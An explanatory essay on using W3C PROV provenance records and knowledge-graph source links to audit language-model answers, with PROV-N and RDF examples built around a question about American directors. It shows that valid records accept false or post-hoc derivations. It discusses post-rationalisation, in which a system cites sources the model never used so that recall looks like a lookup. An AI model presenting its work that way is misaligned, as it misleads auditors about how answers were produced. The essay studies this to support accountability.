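# Can knowledge-graph provenance make language-model answers auditable? W3C PROV and the limits of tracing free-form reasoning

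## Knowledge graphs, model answers and what an auditor must establish

A knowledge graph is a database of facts in which every entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Tom Hooper, nationality, British). A large language model is a program that writes text using patterns it learned from a large body of text. Developers now often connect the two so that the model answers questions with the help of facts from the graph. A reader can then, in principle, trace an answer back to those facts, and then to the documents they came from. A provenance record makes this possible by giving a structured account of what went into an item, which process made it and who was responsible. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, has a standard vocabulary for such records, called PROV.

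A provenance record can cover every step behind an answer produced entirely by a database query. But when a language model takes a few facts from the graph, adds others from its training and reasons to a conclusion, the record may cover little beyond the first step.

### Graph statements and queries

W3C's format for knowledge graphs is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which records facts as statements called triples. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) gives the example (Bob, is interested in, the Mona Lisa). A second triple, (the Mona Lisa, creator, Leonardo da Vinci), also includes the painting, so a program can get from Bob to Leonardo even though no single triple contains both men. A set of triples forms a graph, with things as its nodes and relations as the arrows between them.

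RDF does not guarantee that the statements in a graph are true. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) describes an asserted triple as "a claim that the corresponding proposition is true", and asserting a graph means asserting every triple in it. An auditor who has traced an answer to a graph statement has therefore found somebody's assertion, and still has to ask who made it and on what basis.

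SPARQL is the language for querying an RDF graph. A simple query is a set of triples with variables in some positions, and the database returns every set of values for the variables that makes the triples match statements in the graph, as W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) explains. For example, a query for people interested in Leonardo's paintings combines (?person, is interested in, ?painting) with (?painting, creator, Leonardo da Vinci), and it returns Bob. Such a query cannot return a person or a painting that the graph does not contain.

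### What the model adds

Without external sources, a language model answers from parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this knowledge stops growing when training ends and may be incomplete or wrong, and that the model cannot point to the passage behind an answer even when the answer is right. The weights do not identify that passage either, because they do not link back to the training data by default, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes.

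Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system cuts a collection of documents into chunks and indexes them. When a question comes in, a search component picks the chunks that look relevant and passes them to the model with the question. The owner can update the collection without retraining the model, and can log which chunks the model received. But the model still draws on both the chunks and its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, and the finished text does not show which parts came from which.

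GraphRAG retrieves from a knowledge graph instead of a flat collection of text chunks. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes the usual sequence. A model reads the documents and builds the graph by extracting key concepts and the links between them. A retrieval step then finds the nodes, links or paths relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write a response. In *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026) see an advantage over ordinary RAG, which can find all the right pieces without giving the model an explicit way to connect them, whereas a graph supplies the connections.

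The auditor's job is harder because a model has often built the graph too, and its extraction errors can be in the database before anyone asks a question. Microsoft's GraphRAG also groups the graph into clusters, has a model summarise each cluster, and answers partly from the summaries, so some of the "source" material is itself model-written prose.

An answer usually contains several assertions, which may come from different sources. Researchers who automate fact-checking therefore split an answer into claims, each a single checkable assertion. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) selects a verifiable sentence, rewrites it to stand alone (replacing "he" with a name, for example), identifies the relationships in it and only then splits it into claims. *TriQua* (2026) specifies that the splitting step should extract claims without judging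 whether they are true. The sentence "Tom Hooper is an American director who has worked with a Best Actor winner" contains at least two claims, one about nationality and one about a collaboration. If they came from different sources, a single footnote at the end of the sentence would hide that.

### Three ways to answer from a graph

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) uses a question that illustrates the problem: "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" Answering it involves two tasks. The first is to find candidates by going from the award to its winners, and from the winners to directors they have worked with. The second is to keep only the Americans.

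A database query can do both. Some component, nowadays often a language model, translates the question into SPARQL, and the database returns the answer. In simplified form the query is:

```
SELECT ?director WHERE {
  :BestActorOscar  :winner       ?actor .
  ?actor           :workedWith   ?director .
  ?director        :nationality  :America .
}
```

Tom Hooper directed Colin Firth in *The King's Speech*, for which Firth won the award, so Hooper satisfies the first two lines. He is British, and if the graph lists that as his only nationality, the third line excludes him. The translation into SPARQL can be wrong, but anyone who reads SPARQL can see what the query retrieves, and anyone with access to the same graph can run it again.

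In a retrieval system, a retriever selects statements from the graph, the system pastes them into the prompt, and the model writes the answer itself. Liu and colleagues point out that the retrieved evidence serves only as a prompt. If the retriever returns winners and collaborations but no nationalities, nothing prevents the model from supplying nationalities from its weights.

An agent searches for the statements itself. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from fixed pipelines by who controls the steps. The designer of a pipeline sets their order in advance, while an agent's model chooses during the run whether to retrieve, what to retrieve and how often. For the directors question, an agent might request the award's winners, pick some to pursue, request the directors they have worked with, and write its answer once it has retrieved enough. Liu and colleagues object to picking only some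 winners, because their graph has 97 Best Actor winners and an agent that keeps the best three options at each step discards 94 of them, along with every director reachable only through those 94. Some entries in the graph also lack a readable name. Adrien Brody, for example, can appear as the code "m.0f4vbz", which gives a model no basis for deciding whether to keep him. Directors can therefore be missing from the answer without the reader being able to tell.

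Liu and colleagues' other objection is that the agents they criticise use the graph to find winners and collaborations but rely on the model's memory for nationality. In their example, the model mistakenly identifies Tom Hooper as American, the agent doesn't check the graph, and the answer includes him. The example illustrates what can happen rather than recording a particular run, but they found that the agents they tested commonly relied on memory.

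Actual systems mix these ways of answering. Liu and colleagues built an agent that explores the graph to compose a SPARQL query, including the nationality condition, and falls back on the model's memory when the exploration fails. It is safer for an auditor to ask how each claim was produced than what type of system produced the answer.

### Four questions about a claim

"Auditable" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about provenance comes from treating them as one. An answer is auditable in the full sense if an outsider can settle four questions about each claim in it:

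1. Which documents and graph statements did the material for the claim come from? This is the claim's origin.
2. Does the content of those sources give good reason to accept the claim? This is support.
3. Did the model produce the claim because of those sources? This is use, and it is a question about cause and effect.
4. If the claim is a conclusion, does it follow from its premises?

Logic has a strict standard for the last one. W3C defines one graph as entailing another if every possible arrangement of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true. Much everyday reasoning is reasonable without meeting that standard, so a reviewer will often have to judge how strong an inference is. Whether the premises are true is a separate question in both cases.

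The directors example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the graph holds (Tom Hooper, nationality, British) and (Steven Spielberg, nationality, American), but the agent looks up neither fact and answers that both men qualify.

| Claim | Origin | Support | Use | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooper has worked with a Best Actor winner | Two graph statements | Yes | Yes; without them he would not have been a candidate | Yes, from the two statements |
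| Hooper is American | The model's weights | No; a graph statement contradicts it | None | The model gave no premises |
| Hooper belongs in the answer | Graph and weights together | No | Only for the collaboration | Yes, from the two claims above |
| Spielberg is American | The model's weights | Yes, from a statement the agent never read | None | The model gave no premises |

A reviewer who checked only the logic would miss the error in the third row, which is a faulty premise. The inference itself is valid, because if Hooper were American and had worked with a winner, he would belong in the answer.

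The Spielberg row is more awkward because the claim is true and the graph supports it. A system could cite the graph's nationality statement after the model has answered, and the citation would pass any check of whether the source supports the claim. This is post-rationalisation, which means citing a source that the model did not use to reach its answer. The claim about Spielberg is still true, but the citation misleads readers about the process by making unchecked recall look like a lookup. The same unchecked recall got Hooper's nationality wrong. A model can also use a source that gives its answer almost no support. For example, it might read that Hooper won an Academy Award, an American prize, and conclude that he is American.

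Measurements from working systems show similar gaps. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of models that help sort suspected money-laundering cases, scored whether citations were valid separately from whether they supported what the model had written. A model without retrieval scored 0.62 for validity and 0.54 for support. With retrieval, validity rose to 0.96, but support rose only to 0.83.

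Use is harder to establish than either. One approach is to ask the model which sentences its answer came from. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tried this on five collections of 500 question-and-document pairs each, then asked each question again with only the named sentences as context. The answer was the same in 65% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score would not establish use, because sentences can be enough to produce an answer without being the ones the model relied on when it had the whole document.

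*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system for applying legal rules that has the same difficulty in a different form. A model writes the rules and cites a clause of legislation for each criterion, and a separate program checks that the clause exists. If the model gives no citation, or an invalid one, the program looks for the clause with the most similar wording. That clause may well support the rule, but the similarity doesn't establish that the model worked from it.

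### Who asks which question

A fact-checker mostly wants source text that supports a claim. Lin and colleagues work with journalists who are building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. When a model reads a 35-page file and returns an officer's name, the journalists need the passage that connects that officer to the use of force. Without it, they often read the whole file by hand. If the file contains that passage, the claim is supported, however the model produced it. When a claim is inferred from several passages, the journalists also have to check that it follows from them.

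A developer first needs to know whether the agent used the graph, because the repair depends on the cause of the error. Hooper may appear in the answer because the graph wrongly lists him as American, in which case the graph needs correcting. Or the graph may be right and the agent never consulted it, so editing the graph's statements won't fix the answer.

Regulators tend to start with where an output came from and who was responsible for it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. It gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was running, with which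 prompt templates and settings, and who approved it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under Annex I.

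The bank could learn a good deal about its assistant from records of that sort, but it could not use a list of model versions and approvals to settle the customer's complaint that the recommendation did not fit their income and risk profile. To settle that, the bank would need to check whether the recommendation was supported and whether the conclusion followed.

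## What a W3C PROV record says and what it leaves open

W3C published PROV in 2013, long before developers began using it to trace language-model answers. According to the metadata organisation Dublin Core, an incubator group collected use cases between 2009 and 2010, W3C chartered a working group in 2011, and the group published twelve documents on 30 April 2013. Four are Recommendations, W3C's name for its finished standards: a data model (PROV-DM), an RDF version of that model (PROV-O), a human-readable notation (PROV-N) and a set of consistency rules (PROV-CONSTRAINTS). PROV was meant to let very different systems exchange provenance records, as Groth and Moreau explain in *PROV-Overview* (2013).

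### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes the history of a thing using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a web page, a car or an idea, and it need not be real. An activity, such as running a SPARQL query, takes place over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. People, organisations and running software can all be agents, so the term is broader here than in "AI agent" and includes a model that only answers from the statements in its prompt.

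The phrase "fixed aspects" allows PROV to describe things that change. The BBC's news page changes every day, so Moreau and Missier treat the page of 23 March 2012 as a separate entity, a more specific version of the page in general. Likewise, if someone corrects a graph statement about a director's nationality, the corrected statement is a new entity. Old records still point to the version the model read, provided the database gives the correction a new identifier.

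### A record for the directors question

Suppose a model receives two graph statements, that Colin Firth won the Best Actor Oscar and that he has worked with Tom Hooper, and then writes that Hooper has worked with a Best Actor winner. The record below follows the grammar in *PROV-N* (Moreau and Missier, 2013). The numbers after the double slashes are comments, and a complete file would also need an opening line, a closing line and a web address for the prefix `ex`.

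```
entity(ex:s1, [prov:value="(Best Actor Oscar, winner, Colin Firth)"])   // 1
entity(ex:s2, [prov:value="(Colin Firth, workedWith, Tom Hooper)"])     // 2
entity(ex:claim,
   [prov:value="Tom Hooper has worked with a Best Actor winner"])       // 3
activity(ex:answering)                                                  // 4
used(ex:answering, ex:s1, -)                                            // 5
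used(ex:answering, ex:s2, -)                                            // 6
wasGeneratedBy(ex:claim, ex:answering, -)                               // 7
agent(ex:model, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])                       // 8
agent(ex:company, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])                      // 9
entity(ex:prompt, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])                              // 10
wasAssociatedWith(ex:answering, ex:model, ex:prompt)                    // 11
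actedOnBehalfOf(ex:model, ex:company, ex:answering)                     // 12
wasAttributedTo(ex:claim, ex:model)                                     // 13
```

Lines 1 to 3 declare three entities. Each has an identifier, such as `ex:s1`, and an attribute called `prov:value` that contains its text. The later lines refer only to the identifiers. Line 4 declares the activity of answering, which could also have start and end times.

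Lines 5 and 6 record usage, which Moreau and Missier define as the moment when an activity begins to utilise an entity. Before then, the entity could not have affected the activity. A `used` line therefore records that the entity could have affected the activity from that moment, but not whether it did. If a model receives a statement in its prompt but would have written the same answer without it, the `used` line is still correct. The hyphen at the end of each line marks where the time of the event would go.

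Line 7 records generation, the completion of a new entity by an activity. The claim did not exist before then. Other activities can use it afterwards, for example when a second model summarises the answer.

Lines 8 and 9 declare two agents, the model and the company that runs it. An agent can also be an entity, so a developer can use the same notation to describe the model's history, including its supplier and versions. The investigators in Ojewale and colleagues' mortgage example would want that history.

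Line 10 declares a plan, and line 11 associates the model with the activity and with that plan. A plan is a set of steps that an agent intends to follow. Here the plan is the prompt template, and in a system that answers by database query it could be the SPARQL query. If the template includes an instruction to answer only from the graph, the record will contain that instruction whether or not the model followed it. PROV's rules require only that a plan be an entity.

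Line 12 records a delegation, in which the model acted for the company and the company keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Line 13 attributes the claim to the model. Moreau and Missier illustrate delegation with a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All four are responsible in some way, but the delegation lines do not specify how much responsibility each one bears. A customer with an unsuitable mortgage could identify the bank, the software supplier and the model from such a record but still have no basis for dividing the blame among them.

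### Why `used` does not amount to derivation

No line in the record connects the claim directly to a graph statement. PROV's relation for such a connection is `wasDerivedFrom`, which holds when one entity results from transforming or updating another, or is built from an older one. It implies that the older entity affected the newer one in some way.

Software cannot infer the derivations from lines 5 to 7. The activity used `ex:s1` and generated the claim, but it does not follow that the claim derives from `ex:s1`. Moreau and Missier reject this inference with the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it.

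An agent that answers from a graph may read many statements before it writes a claim, including one about Adrien Brody's award before a claim about Hooper. Suppose it reads 97 statements, one for each Best Actor winner in Liu and colleagues' graph, and then writes an answer with 20 claims. The `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` lines are consistent with any subset of the 1,940 possible links between statements and claims. A developer could record a separate activity for each claim, since PROV lets applications choose their level of detail. But if the model had all 97 statements in its prompt before it wrote the first word, splitting the work into 20 activities with a few statements each would be a guess about what happened.

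Cheney, Missier and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, give the formal version. For a derivation that names its activity, they have this rule, written here for the Hooper claim:

```
IF    wasDerivedFrom(ex:claim, ex:s1, ex:answering, g, u)
THEN  used(u; ex:answering, ex:s1, t1)
 and  wasGeneratedBy(g; ex:claim, ex:answering, t2)
```

The letters `u` and `g` stand for a particular usage and generation, and `t1` and `t2` for their times, which may be unknown. The derivation implies both the usage and the generation, but the two together do not imply the derivation. If the derivation does not name an activity, this rule does not apply, because several activities may lie between the two entities.

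In *Semantics of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, 2013), every derivation has a path that leads from the claim to the event that generated it, then to the activity, the usage event and finally the statement. The path can pass through more than one activity. A history can also contain many such paths that belong to no derivation, so a program that inferred a derivation from every path would sometimes draw a false conclusion from a true record.

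Cheney and colleagues note that no PROV inference makes `wasDerivedFrom` transitive. If the claim derives from `ex:s2`, and `ex:s2` derives from a web page about *The King's Speech*, it does not follow in PROV that the claim derives from the page. This caution is reasonable because the page might have supplied only the spelling of Hooper's name, while the collaboration, which the claim depends on, came from another document. An auditor can still follow the links from claim to statement to page, but must confirm at each step that the relevant information was carried over.

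### Quotation and primary source

Two subtypes of derivation seem more informative, because they concern what a source contains or how close it was to events. A quotation repeats some or all of an entity, such as a passage of text. A primary source is something that an agent with direct experience and knowledge of the topic produced at the time, without hindsight. In PROV-N, both are `wasDerivedFrom` lines with an extra type attribute. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013), the RDF version, provides separate relations for them, `wasQuotedFrom` and `hadPrimarySource`, which are special cases of `wasDerivedFrom`.

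A correct quotation link is useful to an auditor, who can easily look up the verbatim passage and compare it. But Cheney and colleagues' summary of the rules lists "No specific constraints" for both subtypes. The general rules for derivations still apply, so a quotation has to be newer than its source, but no rule requires any of the quoted words to occur in the source. A developer could label the Hooper claim a quotation from `ex:s2`, although the graph statement contains no such sentence, and the record would pass. A program can easily compare the two strings, but the developer has to add that check.

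Primary sources are harder to check because what counts as one is a matter of interpretation, which Moreau and Missier leave to the conventions of each field. Their example is Charles Joseph Minard's 1869 map of Napoleon's 1812 campaign in Russia. They write that Minard "probably used" the journal of a pharmacist who served with the army, but the PROV-N that follows lists the journal as the map's primary source and omits the "probably". A developer could record the uncertainty by adding an attribute for confidence, but PROV does not define one. A reader who had only the code could not distinguish a historian's conjecture from a link that software had logged as it happened.

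### What makes a record valid

PROV does have a test that a record can fail. Cheney and colleagues call a record valid if it describes a consistent history of things and their interactions, and they warn that this is closer to what logicians call consistency than to what they call validity. The test has four steps:

1. Write out all abbreviations and add every line that the inference rules yield. From the delegation in line 12, for example, it follows that the company as well as the model was associated with the answering.
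2. Merge lines about the same item. If they clash, the record is invalid.
3. Put the events in order. Each ordering rule makes one event come no later than another, or strictly before it. If the events form a loop with a "strictly before" in it, the record is invalid.
4. Look for forbidden combinations, such as an identifier that belongs to both an entity and an activity.

Five small edits to the Hooper record show what this catches and what it misses.

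| Edit | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declare `ex:answering` as an entity as well as an activity | Invalid | Nothing can be both |
| Repeat line 7, with a different time in each copy | Invalid | An activity generates an entity in a single event, which has one time |
| Add that the claim derives from `ex:s1` and `ex:s1` from the claim | Invalid | Each would have to be older than the other |
| Give line 5 a later time than line 7 | Valid | The ordering rules disregard clock times |
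| Misspell `ex:model` in line 13 | Valid | The misspelling counts as another agent |

The third edit is a real danger in systems where models write some of the sources. A model's answer can be included in a summary that is later used as evidence for the same answer. If the record keeps the same identifiers throughout, validation detects the circular dependency.

The fourth edit is less reassuring. A system that writes a claim and then fetches a statement to cite would produce timestamps in that order, so they could reveal the post-rationalisation. Cheney and colleagues leave timestamps out of the ordering test because clocks on different systems may disagree. An application may flag suspicious times but does not have to.

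The first worked example in PROV-O contains a misspelling. A man called Derek makes a chart of crime statistics on behalf of `:natonal_newspaper_inc`, but the newspaper's description is under `:national_newspaper_inc`. None of PROV's constraints forbids this. A program that traced responsibility for the chart would reach an organisation that the record doesn't describe.

Under Cheney's semantics, a record is valid exactly when all its statements are true in some possible history. The proof builds such a history from the record's own identifiers and fills the gaps with invented events, without using any observation of the actual system. W3C published this semantics in a Note as one optional interpretation of PROV, but it agrees with the official test on which records are valid.

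### Replacing the claim by its negation

Now change the text in line 3 and leave everything else alone:

```
entity(ex:claim,
   [prov:value="Tom Hooper has never worked with a Best Actor winner"])  // 3
```

The two graph statements contradict this sentence, but the record is still valid. Its identifiers are the same as before, so the inference rules add the same lines, the same merges succeed, and the events fall into the same order.

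Whether a PROV record is valid doesn't depend on the text of the claim it describes. In *An Online Validator for Provenance*, Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides describe a program that applies the full set of constraints. It correctly classified all 168 test records that the W3C working group adopted for judging such programs, including 67 that a validator has to reject. They explain that a validator can ignore any extra attributes except `prov:type`, which affects the check for forbidden combinations. The text of a claim is in `prov:value`, one of the attributes a validator can ignore.

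A valid record can even contain both sentences, each with its own identifier, generated by the same activity and derived from the same two graph statements. In W3C's own material, Lebo and colleagues extend the crime example with a blog post by Derek entitled "More crime happens in cities", which has the government's crime data as its primary source. If Derek had called it "Less crime happens in cities", the provenance would have been equally valid.

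A PROV validator should accept an accurate record of how a model produced a claim, even if the claim is false. Models do produce sentences that contradict the material in their prompts, and an auditor needs a record of when that happens. But the validator does not process what the sentences mean, so it cannot check whether the sources support the claim or whether the claim follows from them, and "valid PROV" should not be taken as a recommendation of the answer.

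### Adding a derivation that never happened

The negation test leaves open whether PROV is at least reliable about the process. Take the error from the directors example, where the agent never looks up Hooper's nationality and calls him American from memory. Add these lines to the record:

```
entity(ex:s3, [prov:value="(Tom Hooper, nationality, British)"])
entity(ex:claim2, [prov:value="Tom Hooper is American"])
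wasGeneratedBy(ex:claim2, ex:answering, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:claim2, ex:s3, ex:answering, -, -)
```

The last line is false because the agent never read `ex:s3`, but the record is still valid. The line names its activity, so the rule for derivations applies, and the first step of validation adds the statement that `ex:answering` used `ex:s3`, which is also false. Someone working with the expanded record may take one line as confirmation of the other, although the second was inferred from the first.

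Moreau and Missier write that PROV does not specify the conditions under which a derivation exists and treats derivations as "determined by unspecified means". The means could be a database engine that tracks every row it combines, a developer's rule that each claim derives from whatever was in the prompt, or the model's own report of its sources. All three would produce the same `wasDerivedFrom` line, but they deserve very different amounts of trust.

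In the Hooper case, a person who compares the two values will notice that something is wrong. The error is harder to notice in the claim about Steven Spielberg, because the graph agrees with the model's recall. A false link to the graph's nationality statement passes validation and also looks right. Only evidence from outside the record, such as the database's request log, would show that the agent never fetched the statement. The program in *Confidently Wrong* attaches the clause with the most similar wording, and a developer who exported that match as a derivation would create a false link without intending to deceive anyone.

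A missing link is as hard to interpret as a false one. Moreau and Missier's grammar cannot express the absence of a relation, so a developer cannot write in plain PROV that the answering did *not* use `ex:s3`. If the line is missing, the model may not have received the statement, or the software may not have logged it. Recall from the model's weights is similarly hard to identify from the record. A developer could accurately declare the weights as an entity and record "Tom Hooper is American" as derived from them. But the weights contribute to every sentence the model writes, so the same link could go on every claim, including those that rest on the graph.

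### Records about records

Since a derivation is only as good as whoever asserted it, an auditor will want to know who that was. PROV's answer is the bundle, a named set of provenance lines that is itself an entity and can therefore have provenance of its own. If the Hooper record is in a bundle called `ex:record1`, two more lines outside it identify its author:

```
entity(ex:record1, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
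wasAttributedTo(ex:record1, ex:logger)
```

Here `ex:logger` is a program that logs each database request as it happens. If the second line named `ex:model` instead, the auditor would know that the model had produced the record of its own work, and could treat it with more suspicion. Bundles also allow several accounts of the same events. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, Bob observes the creation of a first report, Alice observes how a second report derives from it, and each has a bundle. An aggregator can then merge the two into a third bundle, with its own attribution and links back to the original bundles.

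Bundles could be the most useful part of PROV for auditing a model's answer. The database operator, the company that runs the model and an outside reviewer could each publish one, and an auditor could compare them. However, Cheney and colleagues define validity separately for each bundle, so contradictions between bundles don't make them invalid. Suppose one bundle declares a claim and a summary and records that the claim was derived from the summary, while a second bundle records that the summary was derived from the claim. A file that contains both bundles is valid, but a single bundle with the same statements is invalid, because each item would have to be older than the other. To find circular sourcing across organisations, an auditor has to merge the accounts first and make sure that they all use the same identifiers.

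The attribution of a bundle is itself an assertion, so someone can falsely attribute a record to the logging program. A second bundle describing the provenance of the first can be falsely attributed in the same way. An organisation can digitally sign its records to show who issued them, but PROV does not require a signature, and a signature would not guarantee that the contents are true.

### The case for so thin a standard

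In PROV's defense, these tests apply a standard it was not designed to meet. Moreau and Missier want systems to translate their own provenance into a common core that other systems can import and use. The core therefore has to suit every field. Their examples include eggs in a cake, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge and a Picasso destroyed in a plane crash, as well as files and datasets. A relation meaning "gives good reason to accept" would not apply to most of these, since eggs, for example, are not evidence for a cake.

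The working group also left trust judgements to the people who read the records. Moreau and Missier present provenance as information that can help with those judgements. They note that some users will believe an established scientist more readily than a new student, but they give no formula for how much more. This seems right for an open web, because a newspaper, a court and a hospital have different thresholds for relying on a source, and the working group could hardly have set them all in 2013.

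Developers can extend PROV for a particular field by defining their own types of entity, activity and relation, as long as they preserve the meaning of the existing ones. PROV-AGENT, for example, adds terms for recording the work of AI agents. A system for checking answers could add relations to record that a source supports or contradicts a claim. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides also suggest adding field-specific constraints to their validator.

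This reply is a good defence of PROV, but it does not help a company that offers PROV records as proof that its model's answers are auditable. Extending PROV also creates a problem, because PROV does not define the meaning of attributes from outside its own namespace. Suppose one company marks a source with `ex:supports` after a lawyer has read it, and another does so after a similarity score passes 0.8. A third system can import both records without error, but PROV gives it no way to detect that the two marks mean different things. The companies would have to agree on a definition and on a way to check it.

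## Linking each graph statement to its source

The two graph statements in the PROV record for the Hooper claim had their own identifiers, `ex:s1` and `ex:s2`, but triples in an ordinary RDF graph don't have identifiers. The triple (Colin Firth, workedWith, Tom Hooper) has three positions, all filled, so it has no room for the fact's source, such as page 3 of a film encyclopedia. A developer who wants to record the source has to give the statement an identifier first.

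### Naming a statement

The oldest method is reification. The developer names the statement and describes it in four triples: one declares that it is a statement, and the others give its subject, relation and object. A fifth triple links the name to the source. One sourced fact therefore takes six triples, including the original.

A named graph is more compact. An RDF database can hold many graphs, each with its own name, so a developer can put a single statement in a graph by itself and attach the source to the graph's name. In TriG, a text format for files that contain several graphs, this looks as follows:

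```
ex:s2 { ex:ColinFirth ex:workedWith ex:TomHooper . }
ex:s2 prov:wasDerivedFrom ex:page3 .
```

Existing databases can store each statement in its own named graph. But developers often need graph names for other purposes, such as separating suppliers' data, and queries may have to search a very large number of tiny graphs.

RDF 1.2 allows a triple to contain another triple, and it has a shorthand for attaching a source:

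```
ex:ColinFirth ex:workedWith ex:TomHooper ~ ex:s2 {| prov:wasDerivedFrom ex:page3 |} .
```

Written out in full, the line contains three triples:

```
ex:ColinFirth ex:workedWith ex:TomHooper .
ex:s2 rdf:reifies <<( ex:ColinFirth ex:workedWith ex:TomHooper )>> .
ex:s2 prov:wasDerivedFrom ex:page3 .
```

The first triple asserts the collaboration, so ordinary queries find it. The second names the statement, and the third gives its source. If another document reports the same collaboration, the developer can add a second name with its own source and date. RDF-star, the extension this feature grew out of, attached these details directly to the triple, so a reader of a fact with two sources and two dates might be unable to tell which date belonged to which source.

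A developer can also omit the first triple and record a claim without asserting it. In W3C's example, the graph records Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell, but doesn't assert that this is her name. A film graph could likewise record that a fan site calls Hooper American while asserting only that he is British. Vitali and Pasqual (2026) show in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* that whether a source made a claim is independent of whether the claim is true. "According to Giorgio Vasari, Pablo Picasso painted Guernica" attributes a fact to an impossible source, since Vasari died three centuries before Picasso was born. Archbishop Ussher did date the creation of the Earth to 4004 BC, so attributing that date to him is correct even though the date is wrong.

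The main drawback of RDF 1.2 is that it is new. The W3C working group agreed on the design only in 2025, according to KGC's *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), a talk at the Knowledge Graph Conference. W3C published the central specification as a Candidate Recommendation on 7 April 2026, a stage at which it gathers experience from implementers but does not yet endorse the text. The finished standard is still RDF 1.1. The new version of TriG was at the earlier Working Draft stage on 28 May, according to the title page of Bizer and Cyganiak's *RDF 1.2 TriG* (2026). Some software already supports the new triples, including the Java toolkit RDF4J, according to its *RDF 1.2 Triple Terms and SPARQL 1.2*. Developers who share data with older systems will still have to convert it.

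### Nanopublications and Wikidata references

A nanopublication packages a statement so that others can cite it. It has one graph for the assertion, another for its provenance and a third for publication details such as the creator and licence, with a short "head" graph to connect them. *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*, by Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, reports that more than 10 million are publicly available. The paper gives a complete example, in which the gene ANP32A acts as a tumour suppressor in pancreatic cancer. Four triples express the association and another 21 surround it. The provenance graph lists the assertion's source as the web address of CoreKB, the database that holds it, so a reader who wants the underlying papers has to search the database for them.

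Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, gives each claim its own node, to which editors can attach references, qualifiers such as a date, and a rank (preferred, normal or deprecated). *Knowledge Graph Re-engineering Along the Ontological Continuum (extended version)* (2026) lists it among the large graphs that record provenance for individual triples. In a random 20% sample of Wikidata, *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) counted 195.9 million claims, of which 151.6 million, or 77%, had at least one reference. Some of the others don't need one, because Wikidata lets editors leave common knowledge unsourced.

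A reference may also be of little help. Many note only that a fact was "imported from Wikimedia project", which could mean a Wikipedia article with no source of its own. Such references violate Wikidata's referencing policy, and *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how richly Wikidata describes its subjects, excludes them from its count of valid references. *RQSS* (2024), a scoring system for Wikidata's references, rated several subsets of Wikidata high on accuracy and availability but lower on completeness and verifiability. Current figures are hard to find. Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, has a 2026 request for a monthly measure of how often properties that require a citation have one.

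Language models could help find missing references. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, found 53 Wikidata statements about Václav Havel that lacked a mandatory reference. Their system searches the web for each statement and asks a model whether a passage directly confirms it. They tested Llama 3 70B on 1,719 true biomedical statements and the same number of false ones. Of the statements it confirmed, 88% were true, but it confirmed only 44% of the true statements. A current model would probably do better.

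In one of their examples, for the statement that Havel received the Concordia Prize, the model found "direct proof" in a list of awards on an astrology site's birth-chart page. If the site copied the list from Wikidata, the new reference would be circular even though the passage matches the statement perfectly, and a better model wouldn't solve that problem.

### When a model writes the graph

A Wikidata editor who adds a statement and a reference is expected to have read the source. In GraphRAG, a model generates the statements from a passage, and the surrounding software automatically attaches that passage as their source. This link records which passage the model received, but the software cannot check whether the passage contains the stated fact.

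Suppose the passage reads, "Tom Hooper directed Colin Firth in *The King's Speech*." A model might extract the collaboration and add (Tom Hooper, nationality, British) from its parametric knowledge. Both statements get the same link to the passage. The second is true, but the passage doesn't support it, and a later answer that draws on it will appear to be backed by the passage. An auditor therefore needs to ask about the origin, support and use of the statements in the graph as well as of the answers built on them.

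TrustGraph's *Explainability* documents a system that records this kind of extraction in PROV-O. TrustGraph splits each document into pages and each page into chunks, and a model then extracts a group of statements, called a subgraph, from each chunk. For the film encyclopedia, the links would look roughly like this:

```
ex:page3      prov:wasDerivedFrom  ex:encyclopedia .
ex:chunk12    prov:wasDerivedFrom  ex:page3 .
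ex:subgraph40 prov:wasDerivedFrom  ex:chunk12 .
```

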